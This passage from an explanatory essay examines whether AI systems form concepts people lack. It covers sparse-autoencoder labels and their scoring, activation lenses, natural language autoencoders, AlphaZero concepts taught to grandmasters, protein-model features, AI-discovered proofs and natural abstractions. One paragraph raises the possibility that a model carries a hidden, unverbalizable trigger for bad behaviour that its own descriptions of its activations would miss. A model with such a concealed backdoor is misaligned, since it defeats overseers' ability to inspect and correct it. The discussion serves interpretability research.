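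Labels can be too broad even when the concept is familiar. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, describes as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description didn't activate the feature at all, because it responds to code in the programming language Dart. An existing method had labelled another feature "third-person singular verbs", but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both features could be labelled more accurately in ordinary words, but if they couldn't, the broad labels would probably have stayed.

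### A label that scores 97 per cent

Scoring doesn't always catch the problem. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages out of 1,000,000. The passages that activate it most strongly are all about the last stage of chess games, so someone labels the feature "chess endgames". That label fits 5,000 passages, including 950 of the 1,000 that activate the feature.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
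|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 950 | 4,050 | 5,000 |
| Label doesn't fit | 50 | 994,950 | 995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

A common way to score a label is balanced accuracy, the average of how often it is right about active passages and how often it is right about inactive ones:

½ × (950 / 1,000 + 994,950 / 999,000) ≈ 97 per cent

This looks excellent, yet only 950 of the 5,000 endgame passages, or 19 per cent, activate the feature. The label does not distinguish those from the other 4,050. A smaller test would probably not reveal the problem either. If a scorer compares 100 active passages with 100 random inactive ones, two out of three such tests won't include any endgame passages that leave the feature inactive.

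The score would be 97 per cent whether the feature responded to a type of endgame that chess players already have a name for or to a distinction no player has ever made.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the same weakness with six pictures of animals and a neuron that responds only to pets. In one popular test, people see the pictures that activate the neuron and judge whether the description fits. "Animal" and "pet" both get perfect scores because the test leaves out the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring methods by altering correct labels to make them too narrow or too broad. Only five methods passed both checks. The methods that failed included comparing the strongest examples with random text, as Templeton and colleagues had done.

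The F1 score did pass, and the endgame label would score 0.32 on it. The 95 per cent score for Goodfire's neuron descriptions also came from a comparison with random text.

Tian and colleagues found real features that behave like the invented one. They gave a language model a feature's examples without a label, asked it to write similar passages, and checked how many of the new passages activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79 per cent of 62 passages that had failed to activate their features "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate them. People reading the same texts mostly can't see the differences these features depend on.

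An unfamiliar concept would produce this result, but so can sparsity, a more ordinary cause. Because sparsity favors using few features, a general feature for mathematics may stay inactive whenever a more specific one for algebra is active. Tian and colleagues also found that features became less reliable on average as dictionaries for the same layer of the same model grew from 65,000 features to a million. The model hadn't changed, so at least some of the unreliability must come from the dictionaries.

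A stricter score would reveal the mismatch but wouldn't explain it. If no human description fits the endgame feature better, its best score stays at 0.32, and a team that ignores everything below 0.5 will treat the feature as noise.

Some measures, by definition, reward only human concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as how well features align with concepts that people understand, and measures it using attributes that people have marked in images, such as a bird's striped belly. This is reasonable for finding those attributes, but a feature for an important property that no annotator had marked would earn no credit. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, because features in larger ones can respond less reliably when a single marked attribute changes.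 Following this advice means choosing a dictionary by how well it captures human concepts.

### Choosing what to report

Researchers have to decide which of a dictionary's millions of features to publish. The safety-relevant features that Anthropic reported for Sonnet have descriptions such as political revolution, betrayal and biological weapons. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 of these features from the smallest dictionary and found counterparts for only 7 among those reported for the largest. A commenter objected that the published list was probably incomplete, and was 80 per cent confident that the full dictionary would contain more counterparts.

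The tally therefore can't show whether the larger dictionary lacked those features or Anthropic didn't report them. Someone with access to the dictionary could find out by searching for a betrayal feature, but they couldn't search for a machine-only concept this way because there is no search term for it.

### Reading activations as words

Some newer tools do without a dictionary and translate activations directly into words. Anthropic introduced one of them, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, as Anthropic explains in a summary for general readers, the lens looks for a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. The calculation has two steps:

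J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

shares = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. J is a table of how a small change in *h* affects h_final, averaged over a thousand texts. W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Researchers then read the words with the largest shares.

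The lens can reveal thoughts that the model doesn't write down. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the word "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, agrees that the lens is finding something significant.

Because the shares always add up to 1, some words rank highest even when none of them fits. For the endgame feature, the lens might return "chess", "king" and "draw", which are good hints but explain no more than the label did. A concept with little average effect on any particular word would hardly influence the list. Anthropic's researchers sometimes got lists of words that they "cannot make sense of", and they don't know whether these come from noise, from concepts without a one-word name or from real content they failed to recognise.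 They warn that a plan might not show up clearly if its central concept has no one-word name.

The lens shows even a familiar term such as "prompt injection" as two separate words. The researchers have begun to extend it to phrases, but someone still has to supply the phrases.

The part of the activations that the lens can express in a few words never accounted for more than 10 per cent of their variance, but the rest may still include ordinary concepts. In one experiment, Sonnet predicted an adjective as the next word of a passage that called for one, but "adjective" wasn't among the lens's top words. It did appear when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next. A model can therefore use an ordinary concept without the lens showing it, so a concept's absence from the list isn't evidence that the concept is alien.

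Later versions of the lens give cleaner results. *R-lens* describes a change to the calculation that produces fewer irrelevant words, especially in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, added this change to the J++ lens, their successor to the Jacobian lens. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It then filters out spurious words. The result is still one table per layer that turns activations into vocabulary items.

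In tests by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++ lens better revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, so much of what it removes is presumably noise. But if some of the unreadable lists reflected unfamiliar content, this kind of cleaning could remove those lists too.

### Reading activations as sentences

Sentences can express far more than a list of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder has two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, predicts the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for reducing the squared error of the reconstruction, and researchers don't have to specify in advance which concepts to look for. The method may also pick up information that isn't stored along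 linear directions, which dictionaries and probes can miss.

The method has led to real discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The method's descriptions kept referring to Russian, even before anything in the message plausibly suggested it, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. They found it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. Although the finding was unexpected, it involved only familiar concepts.

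Reconstructing an activation doesn't require readable text. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary passages, and later added a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. Human concepts therefore enter before the main training begins. If a concept had no name, garbled text might describe it better than a readable sentence, but no person could use the description.

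The finished descriptions seem to work mostly through their ordinary meaning, because paraphrasing them or translating them into French makes the reconstructions only slightly worse. The reconstructor recovers between 60 and 80 per cent of the variance from them. The remainder includes anything the words fail to convey, probably mixed with a lot of unimportant detail.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true, either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that used deliberately false summaries written by Claude for the first stage of training. The autoencoder still recovered 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for one trained on normal summaries. Yet 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible, and only 7.6 per cent of the statements from the autoencoder trained on normal summaries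 were plausible.

One possible reason is that the false summaries usually still quoted the end of the passage correctly, which is especially useful for reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Opus 4.6 is more reliable. About 64 per cent of its claims about the theme of a text are correct, compared with only 24 per cent of its claims about details.

This method might work well for a concept that has no word but can be explained briefly. It can produce "fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other", where a lens would return something like "edge" and "texture". But the definition of a patient group based on 40,000 weights won't fit into 500 tokens, so the description might mention only the patients' most common diagnosis. A concept that takes years to learn would need a course of lessons, and the training doesn't reward the verbalizer for teaching.

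In the last two cases, the result might be a fluent description of something familiar. Researchers can catch false claims about a text by reading it, but they can't check a claim about an unfamiliar concept that way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". For example, a model might have a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that it can't put into words, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. They aren't sure their method would find such a trigger. Tools that work directly on activations may not have this weakness, but they would find a direction that someone would still have to interpret.

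## Evidence from systems that outperform people

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so even a perfect interpretability method might find few concepts in them that people lack. A system that learned without people, or that does something people can't, is a better place to look. Researchers have examined chess programs and models of proteins and genes. In 2026, AI systems also solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

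### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network suggests moves for a given position and estimates who is winning. Combined with a search procedure that uses those estimates to explore what might happen next, the network plays better than any person.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether human concepts would appear in a network that had not learned from human data. Earlier networks with readable concepts had learned from human data, so the concepts might have come from there. Chess was convenient because programmers had already written exact definitions of many human concepts into conventional chess engines, such as passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and king safety. The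 researchers trained linear probes to predict these concepts from AlphaZero's activations at every stage of the network and at many points during training.

Many of the probes worked, and they often did better on the activations than on the raw description of the board, so the network must have computed something relevant to the concept. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. Early in training, AlphaZero's judgement of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had left, and king safety and mobility became important only later. The journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* concludes that researchers should expect to find human-understandable concepts in a broader range of systems.

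The human chess concepts that probes find in AlphaZero show that human and machine ontologies can overlap a great deal even when the machine learns without human data. But a probe can only find a concept that someone has already defined, and finding it shows that the information is present, not that AlphaZero uses it. The probes also tended to reconstruct concepts incompletely. AlphaZero's version of king safety, for example, may differ from the human one, or the network may store some of it in a form that a linear probe misses.

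### Teaching four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked. To decide where to look, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the human ones, so the extra 412 dimensions suggest that the network represents something that rarely comes up in human play.

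The researchers then searched AlphaZero's games for positions where one version of the program chose a different move from a clearly stronger version. The right move in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

To get from positions to concepts, they used the search procedure, which prefers one sequence of moves and rejects others. They assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a direction *v* in the activations such that

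v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Among the directions that pass this test, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which favours directions that involve few neurons. (The test needs a margin in practice, because a direction made up entirely of zeros would otherwise pass.) This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably because a solution that no small change improves is also the best one overall.

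Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations of (2, 5, 1) after the preferred move and (2, 3, 4) after the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) passes because it gives the preferred move a higher score, 5 against 3. The direction (0, 0, −1) also passes, with scores of −1 and −4. Adding more rejected sequences narrows the choice of directions.

This procedure produces many directions, most of little interest. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, including any that the earlier versions had already learned.

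The team then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better fit. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

A concept can pass the novelty test without being new to people, because a grandmaster may know an idea well but seldom get to play it. The researchers also selected concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would never learn.

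*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved the puzzles unaided. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

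| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is probably still real, but less certain than the published standard error implies.

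A bigger weakness is that the study describes no control group for the grandmasters, although it did compare the AI student's training with training on random positions. A player who noticed that the answer was usually a quiet, surprising move might have done better on puzzles for any concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players this strong already look for moves that aren't obvious. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then taken the same final test. The scoring may also have missed some learning, since Schut and colleagues report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments but chose a different one.

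Those comments give some idea of what the players understood. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but Black's pawn had moved to h6, which weakened the king's protection. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained that the pawn on h6 also gave White something to attack. This player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for the concept and two out of four in the final test.

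The grandmaster could therefore explain individual moves in ordinary chess terms. The connection between the puzzles is much harder to explain. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, but accept that this description may be incomplete. They describe another concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which could apply to many games. The only precise definition of either concept is still a list of numbers.

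One player failed to learn one of the concepts. The player found AlphaZero's move in a practice puzzle but missed part of the plan behind it, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a test puzzle. In both positions, AlphaZero's moves favored space and active pieces over winning back material. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize differently from AlphaZero, and that players may need more examples to learn this concept.

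AlphaZero's chess concepts seem to be unnamed or difficult rather than ungraspable. People have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice pieces, but they can learn from AlphaZero when to combine these techniques. Four of the world's best players apparently learned some of this from a handful of examples, though a club player might need years. Some of AlphaZero's advantage also comes from calculating more lines than a person can, which people can't learn from puzzles.

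### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and its network can choose a move without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network considers future moves internally or only recognises patterns. They used tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without thinking ahead. Activation patching showed that activations on the squares where pieces would land in later moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of the current move. Blocking a single attention connection that carried this information also made the network much less likely to choose the correct move.

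*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one sequence of moves, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. An algorithm found inside a network therefore may not determine the network's answer.

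None of this involves an unfamiliar concept. Every chess player understands thinking ahead, so researchers knew what to test for. They still don't know exactly how Leela looks ahead. The method might turn out to be as familiar as the trigonometry in the network that learned modular addition, or much less familiar.

### Features that match no known biology

A protein language model learns by predicting what researchers have hidden in sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. To do this well, it has to learn patterns that biologists may not have noticed. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on these models and compare the resulting features with expert annotations in the Swiss-Prot protein database.

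The results differ greatly depending on whether one counts concepts or features. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a list of 476 known concepts. For a model with 3 billion parameters, 233 of them (49 per cent) had a feature that matched with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with only 15 to 20 per cent for a model with 8 million parameters. But the larger model's dictionary had 20,480 features and at most 2,677 matches between a feature and a concept, so no more than 13 per cent of its features can have matched anything on the list.

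The figure is almost the same for a newer model. *RumiFold* (2026) reports a dictionary of 16,384 features and a much longer list of concepts, with more than 9,000 entries. Of the features that were ever active, 13.7 per cent matched a concept on the list, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. Most of the matches are therefore not due to chance. Most of the matching features detect a known family of proteins or a domain, which is a part that many proteins share.

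Some of the other 86 per cent of features may reflect undiscovered biology, but a feature can also go unmatched because it is noise, covers only part of a known concept, or tracks something well known that Swiss-Prot doesn't record. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explores the last possibility by comparing features with the local shape of the protein. If a feature turns out to respond to a particular bend, it will be explained by a known concept rather than a new one.

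Much less seems unknown when language models describe the features. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features in a dictionary for another protein model. By the published counts, about 98 per cent of them fall into eleven familiar categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs. But this mainly shows that a language model will describe any feature it is given. A feature that responds to an unknown property of binding sites would probably be put under "binding sites".

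Models of gene activity in single cells have the same problem. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), between 41 and 55 per cent of the features matched no annotation. At least 95 per cent of these unmatched features tended to be active alongside annotated ones, but this is weak evidence that they represent related biology. The features formed only 6 to 12 large groups, so almost any feature would have shared a group with an annotated one. The study didn't test the features by changing genes and observing the effects.

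Turning an unmatched feature into a discovery would take an experiment of that kind. If a feature seems to mark an unknown active site, for example, biologists can alter the site and see whether the protein stops working. There doesn't yet seem to be a published case of an unmatched dictionary feature leading to a new biological concept that experiments confirmed.

The closest thing to a discovery comes from Goodfire's work on Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire found that it relied mainly on patterns in the lengths of the fragments, and built a much simpler classifier based on this finding. On an independent group of people, the classifier generalised better than the kinds of marker reported in earlier studies. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*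 calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

The independent test makes this a stronger result than a plausible label, although experiments still have to validate the specific markers before they can be used in medicine. But it provides little evidence about machine-only concepts. Anyone can understand the length of a DNA fragment, and the trade publication GEN reports that fragment patterns reflect known processes, such as how a cell died. The connection with Alzheimer's was new. At most, the particular pattern was an unnamed concept that a few sentences can explain.

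### Proofs that people can read

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. For decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent, and computer scientists assumed that none existed and used that assumption as evidence that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, the smaller exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and large overheads outweigh that saving, but the algorithm proves that the assumption was false.

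People can follow the main idea. Earlier work had shown how to turn 3SUM into the problem of finding selected entries in a huge table, the product of two long, thin tables. Working out the selected entries one at a time is slow, but computing the whole table wastes effort on entries nobody needs. Claude's algorithm starts from a 1982 method for multiplying tables, which repeatedly splits the work into smaller multiplications. It skips every smaller multiplication that doesn't contribute to a selected entry.

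Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches without success. This one works because an algebraic identity from 1981 lets many selected entries share the same small multiplications, which keeps the total number low enough.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand the algorithm, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. They wrote the central section so that non-specialists could follow it. They left out some versions, generated with Claude, that were slightly faster but much more complicated, so the fastest available algorithm was not the easiest to understand.

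Other researchers soon understood the result well enough to go beyond it. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) presented a different 3SUM algorithm in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. It replaces the table multiplication with simple subtraction tricks and takes about five pages. They also refuted the corresponding assumption for five, seven and every larger odd count of numbers, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do. Meanwhile, Fischer (2026) began to sort out which geometric problems are still hard now that the old evidence no longer holds, in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*.

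Claude's idea was a new use of techniques from the early 1980s. To specialists, it was an unnamed concept that could be explained in a few pages. Anyone else would first need to study the subject for years, as they would for most research in mathematics.

Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which appeared in December 2026, is even shorter, at five pages, as Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. The problem concerns transformations that map each point of a space to a point in the same space. Rotating a ball, for example, leaves every point on its axis in place, so the rotation preserves the axis, which is a smaller part of the space. Mathematicians had long asked whether every transformation of a certain well-behaved kind, on an infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space, must preserve some smaller part in this way. Claude constructed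 a transformation of that kind that preserves no such part.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself ran the formal version of the proof through three separate proof checkers, and it passed all three. One checker processed more than 785,000 definitions and statements. Nobody has to understand these to know that the result is true. Understanding why it is true depends on the five-page argument, which other mathematicians have had only a few days to study. So far, this looks like another new construction that specialists can follow once someone shows it to them.

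A person can understand a proof without understanding the computation that found it. Anyone can check that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, but the equation doesn't show whether the person who found it tried one prime number after another or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

The 3SUM paper explains why the algorithm works, but the proof doesn't show why the 1981 identity looked promising to Claude when experts had tried others. Claude may have reasoned much as a mathematician would, or it may have used a concept that people lack to judge which ideas tend to work. The published proof could be identical in either case. To find out, researchers would have to study the model's activations while it worked on the problem, with all the limits of coverage and labelling that they face elsewhere.

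A written proof also has to use the language of mathematics, so if Claude relied on a concept it couldn't express in that language, the concept would not appear in the proof. These results are therefore good evidence that a system can outperform specialists and still produce something they understand, but weak evidence about whether its internal concepts are human ones.

### Physics that nobody can follow

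Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who researches AI for physics, expects that physicists will soon face solutions they can't understand. He considers this unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and he calls it the "dystopia of future science". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, reports that he still hopes new tools, perhaps built with AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

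The mathematical results don't rule out what Krenn fears. A proof has to set out its argument step by step, but a network that predicts how a physical system will behave only has to match the measurements. It might do so through millions of small adjustments that never appear as an argument. Theoretical physics is closer to mathematics in this respect. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (November 2026), for example, concerns questions whose answers physicists can set out as arguments.

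Krenn and Champion (2026) describe a more hopeful example from Krenn's own work, an algorithm called Theseus that designs quantum optics experiments. Theseus represents each design as a graph of connected points and removes whatever the design doesn't need. People can usually understand the simplified design immediately. One design produced entangled particles along with a signal that it had succeeded. The researchers recognised why it worked and extended the idea to more complex quantum states.

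That design was an unnamed concept, and Theseus could make it clear because the design had a simple core. Other solutions might stop working if they lost any significant part. They would be oversized concepts at best, even if physicists understood every component. Krenn's warning is about oversized or ungraspable solutions, and it remains a forecast.

The method that worked with grandmasters may not help much if the forecast comes true. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unsatisfied with methods they couldn't fully explain to their peers.

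## Whether more capable networks converge on human concepts

Researchers have looked inside only a few systems that outperform people. They should base their expectations of future models partly on whether a network's concepts become more human or less human as the network improves.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, answered this question with a curve of how interpretable models are as they get stronger. It starts high, dips, climbs until about human level and then falls. Evan Hubinger (2019) published the curve with an explanation in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

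| Strength of model | Concepts | Reason | Evidence in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | Clear | A few numbers with obvious meanings | Linear regression |
| Middling | Confused | Too little capacity for the concepts the task needs | AlexNet |
| Approaching human level | Clearer again | Enough capacity for the full concepts | InceptionV1 |
| Beyond human level | "still crisp but now quite alien" | Models move past human concepts | None |

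A linear regression that predicts house prices might have one number for floor area and another for bedrooms, both easy to interpret. Models in the dip are more complicated but too small to represent the concepts they need. A network without room for a proper wheel detector might detect "dark and round" instead, which also picks out plates. A larger network can represent wheels properly. Hubinger gives little reason for the final fall, but a plausible reason is that if human concepts aren't the best ones for a task, nothing obvious would prevent a system that outperforms people from learning others.

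The curve was based on only one comparison between networks, in which InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, seemed easier to interpret than AlexNet, one from 2012. This comparison covers a short part of the curve's rising stretch and none of its final fall.

In the comments on the post, Olah confirmed that Hubinger had described his views fairly accurately. When someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's self-taught Go program, would be on the curve, Olah replied that he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected the curve's decline, at least at first, to consist of useful abstractions that take more and more work to learn, rather than ones people can't grasp at all.

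Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, thought the evidence was weak. Image classifiers seemed to have nearly human concepts, but nobody knew how the networks constructed them. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to recover. People understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists can't recover them from the wiring of a brain. Go players had learned a lot from the moves of strong programs, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside one. The study with four grandmasters has since provided something like this for chess.

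A single curve also implies that all of a model's concepts become alien at the same time. AlphaZero plays far beyond human level, yet probes found the concept of king safety in it alongside ideas that grandmasters had to learn. Later counts of readable neurons in networks of different sizes provide evidence about the middle of the curve but not its end. Hubinger suspected that the final fall would disappear if the overseer had help from AI.

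### Natural abstractions

One argument for convergence starts from the world that networks learn about. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* sets out its premises:

- For most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than the system itself.
- These small summaries are the concepts that people typically use.
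- Many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same ones.

For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone who wants to know whether its container will burst needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure.

Even if the world has good summaries and capable learners will find them, people may not already have them all. Europeans did arithmetic without a zero for well over a thousand years. If a network learned a natural abstraction that people hadn't reached yet, it would have a machine-only concept because it was good at finding natural abstractions. The premise that people already have these abstractions therefore matters most for conceptual reach, and it is also the hardest to defend for fields where people still understand little.

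*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since developed that description further in *Natural Latents*, where they prove a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be recoverable from another's.

Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. They may explain these observations by different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

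mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here P is probability, and H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, seeing one observation doesn't help her predict the other. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a factory fills two bags from every batch of marbles. Each batch is entirely red or entirely blue, and the number of marbles in each bag varies independently. Colour is then a natural latent, because anyone who opens either bag learns the colour, and once they know it, counting the marbles in that bag doesn't help them predict what is in the other.

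Bob explains the connection between the bags by which of six machines made the batch. Machines 1 to 3 make red marbles and machines 4 to 6 make blue ones, so the machine number determines the colour. The theorem guarantees that any variable that fully explains the connection determines the colour, because otherwise the bags would still match in a way the variable didn't explain.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the contents of either bag as his latent, since each trivially explains the connection. So Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers only if each bag on its own determines hers, which is the redundancy condition.

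Real concepts usually meet these conditions only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The same side will usually be more common in both batches. Seeing one batch leaves, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common in the other. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

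Natural latents don't always exist. If each bag held a single marble and the colours matched only four times in five, nothing learned from one bag could be learned with certainty from the other, so no exact natural latent would connect them.

The theorem is more reassuring about human concepts than about machine ones. Alice could be a person and Bob an AI that makes the same predictions about a gas. If temperature is a natural latent, and the AI has variables that explain how the gas's parts are related, those variables must determine the temperature. Researchers could therefore hope to find temperature somewhere in the AI.

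Conceptual reach requires the reverse guarantee, that human concepts determine the AI's. With the roles of humans and AI swapped, the theorem guarantees this only if people make the same predictions as the AI and have concepts that fully explain the observations. People don't meet that condition when an AI predicts something better than anyone can, which is also when the AI seems most likely to have concepts that people lack.

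Even when the guarantee holds, it may not help a person learn the concept. It ensures that a rule exists for translating one variable into another, but the rule need not be short and could have 40,000 weights.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell think there is already ample evidence that concepts converge in practice. Some of it comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this comparison, photographs and text are the shadows, and larger networks recover more of the world that casts them.

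Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect more capable networks to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves networks with fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest this tendency gets stronger with size. All three are reasons to expect convergence on whatever works best, which would mean human concepts only if those work best.

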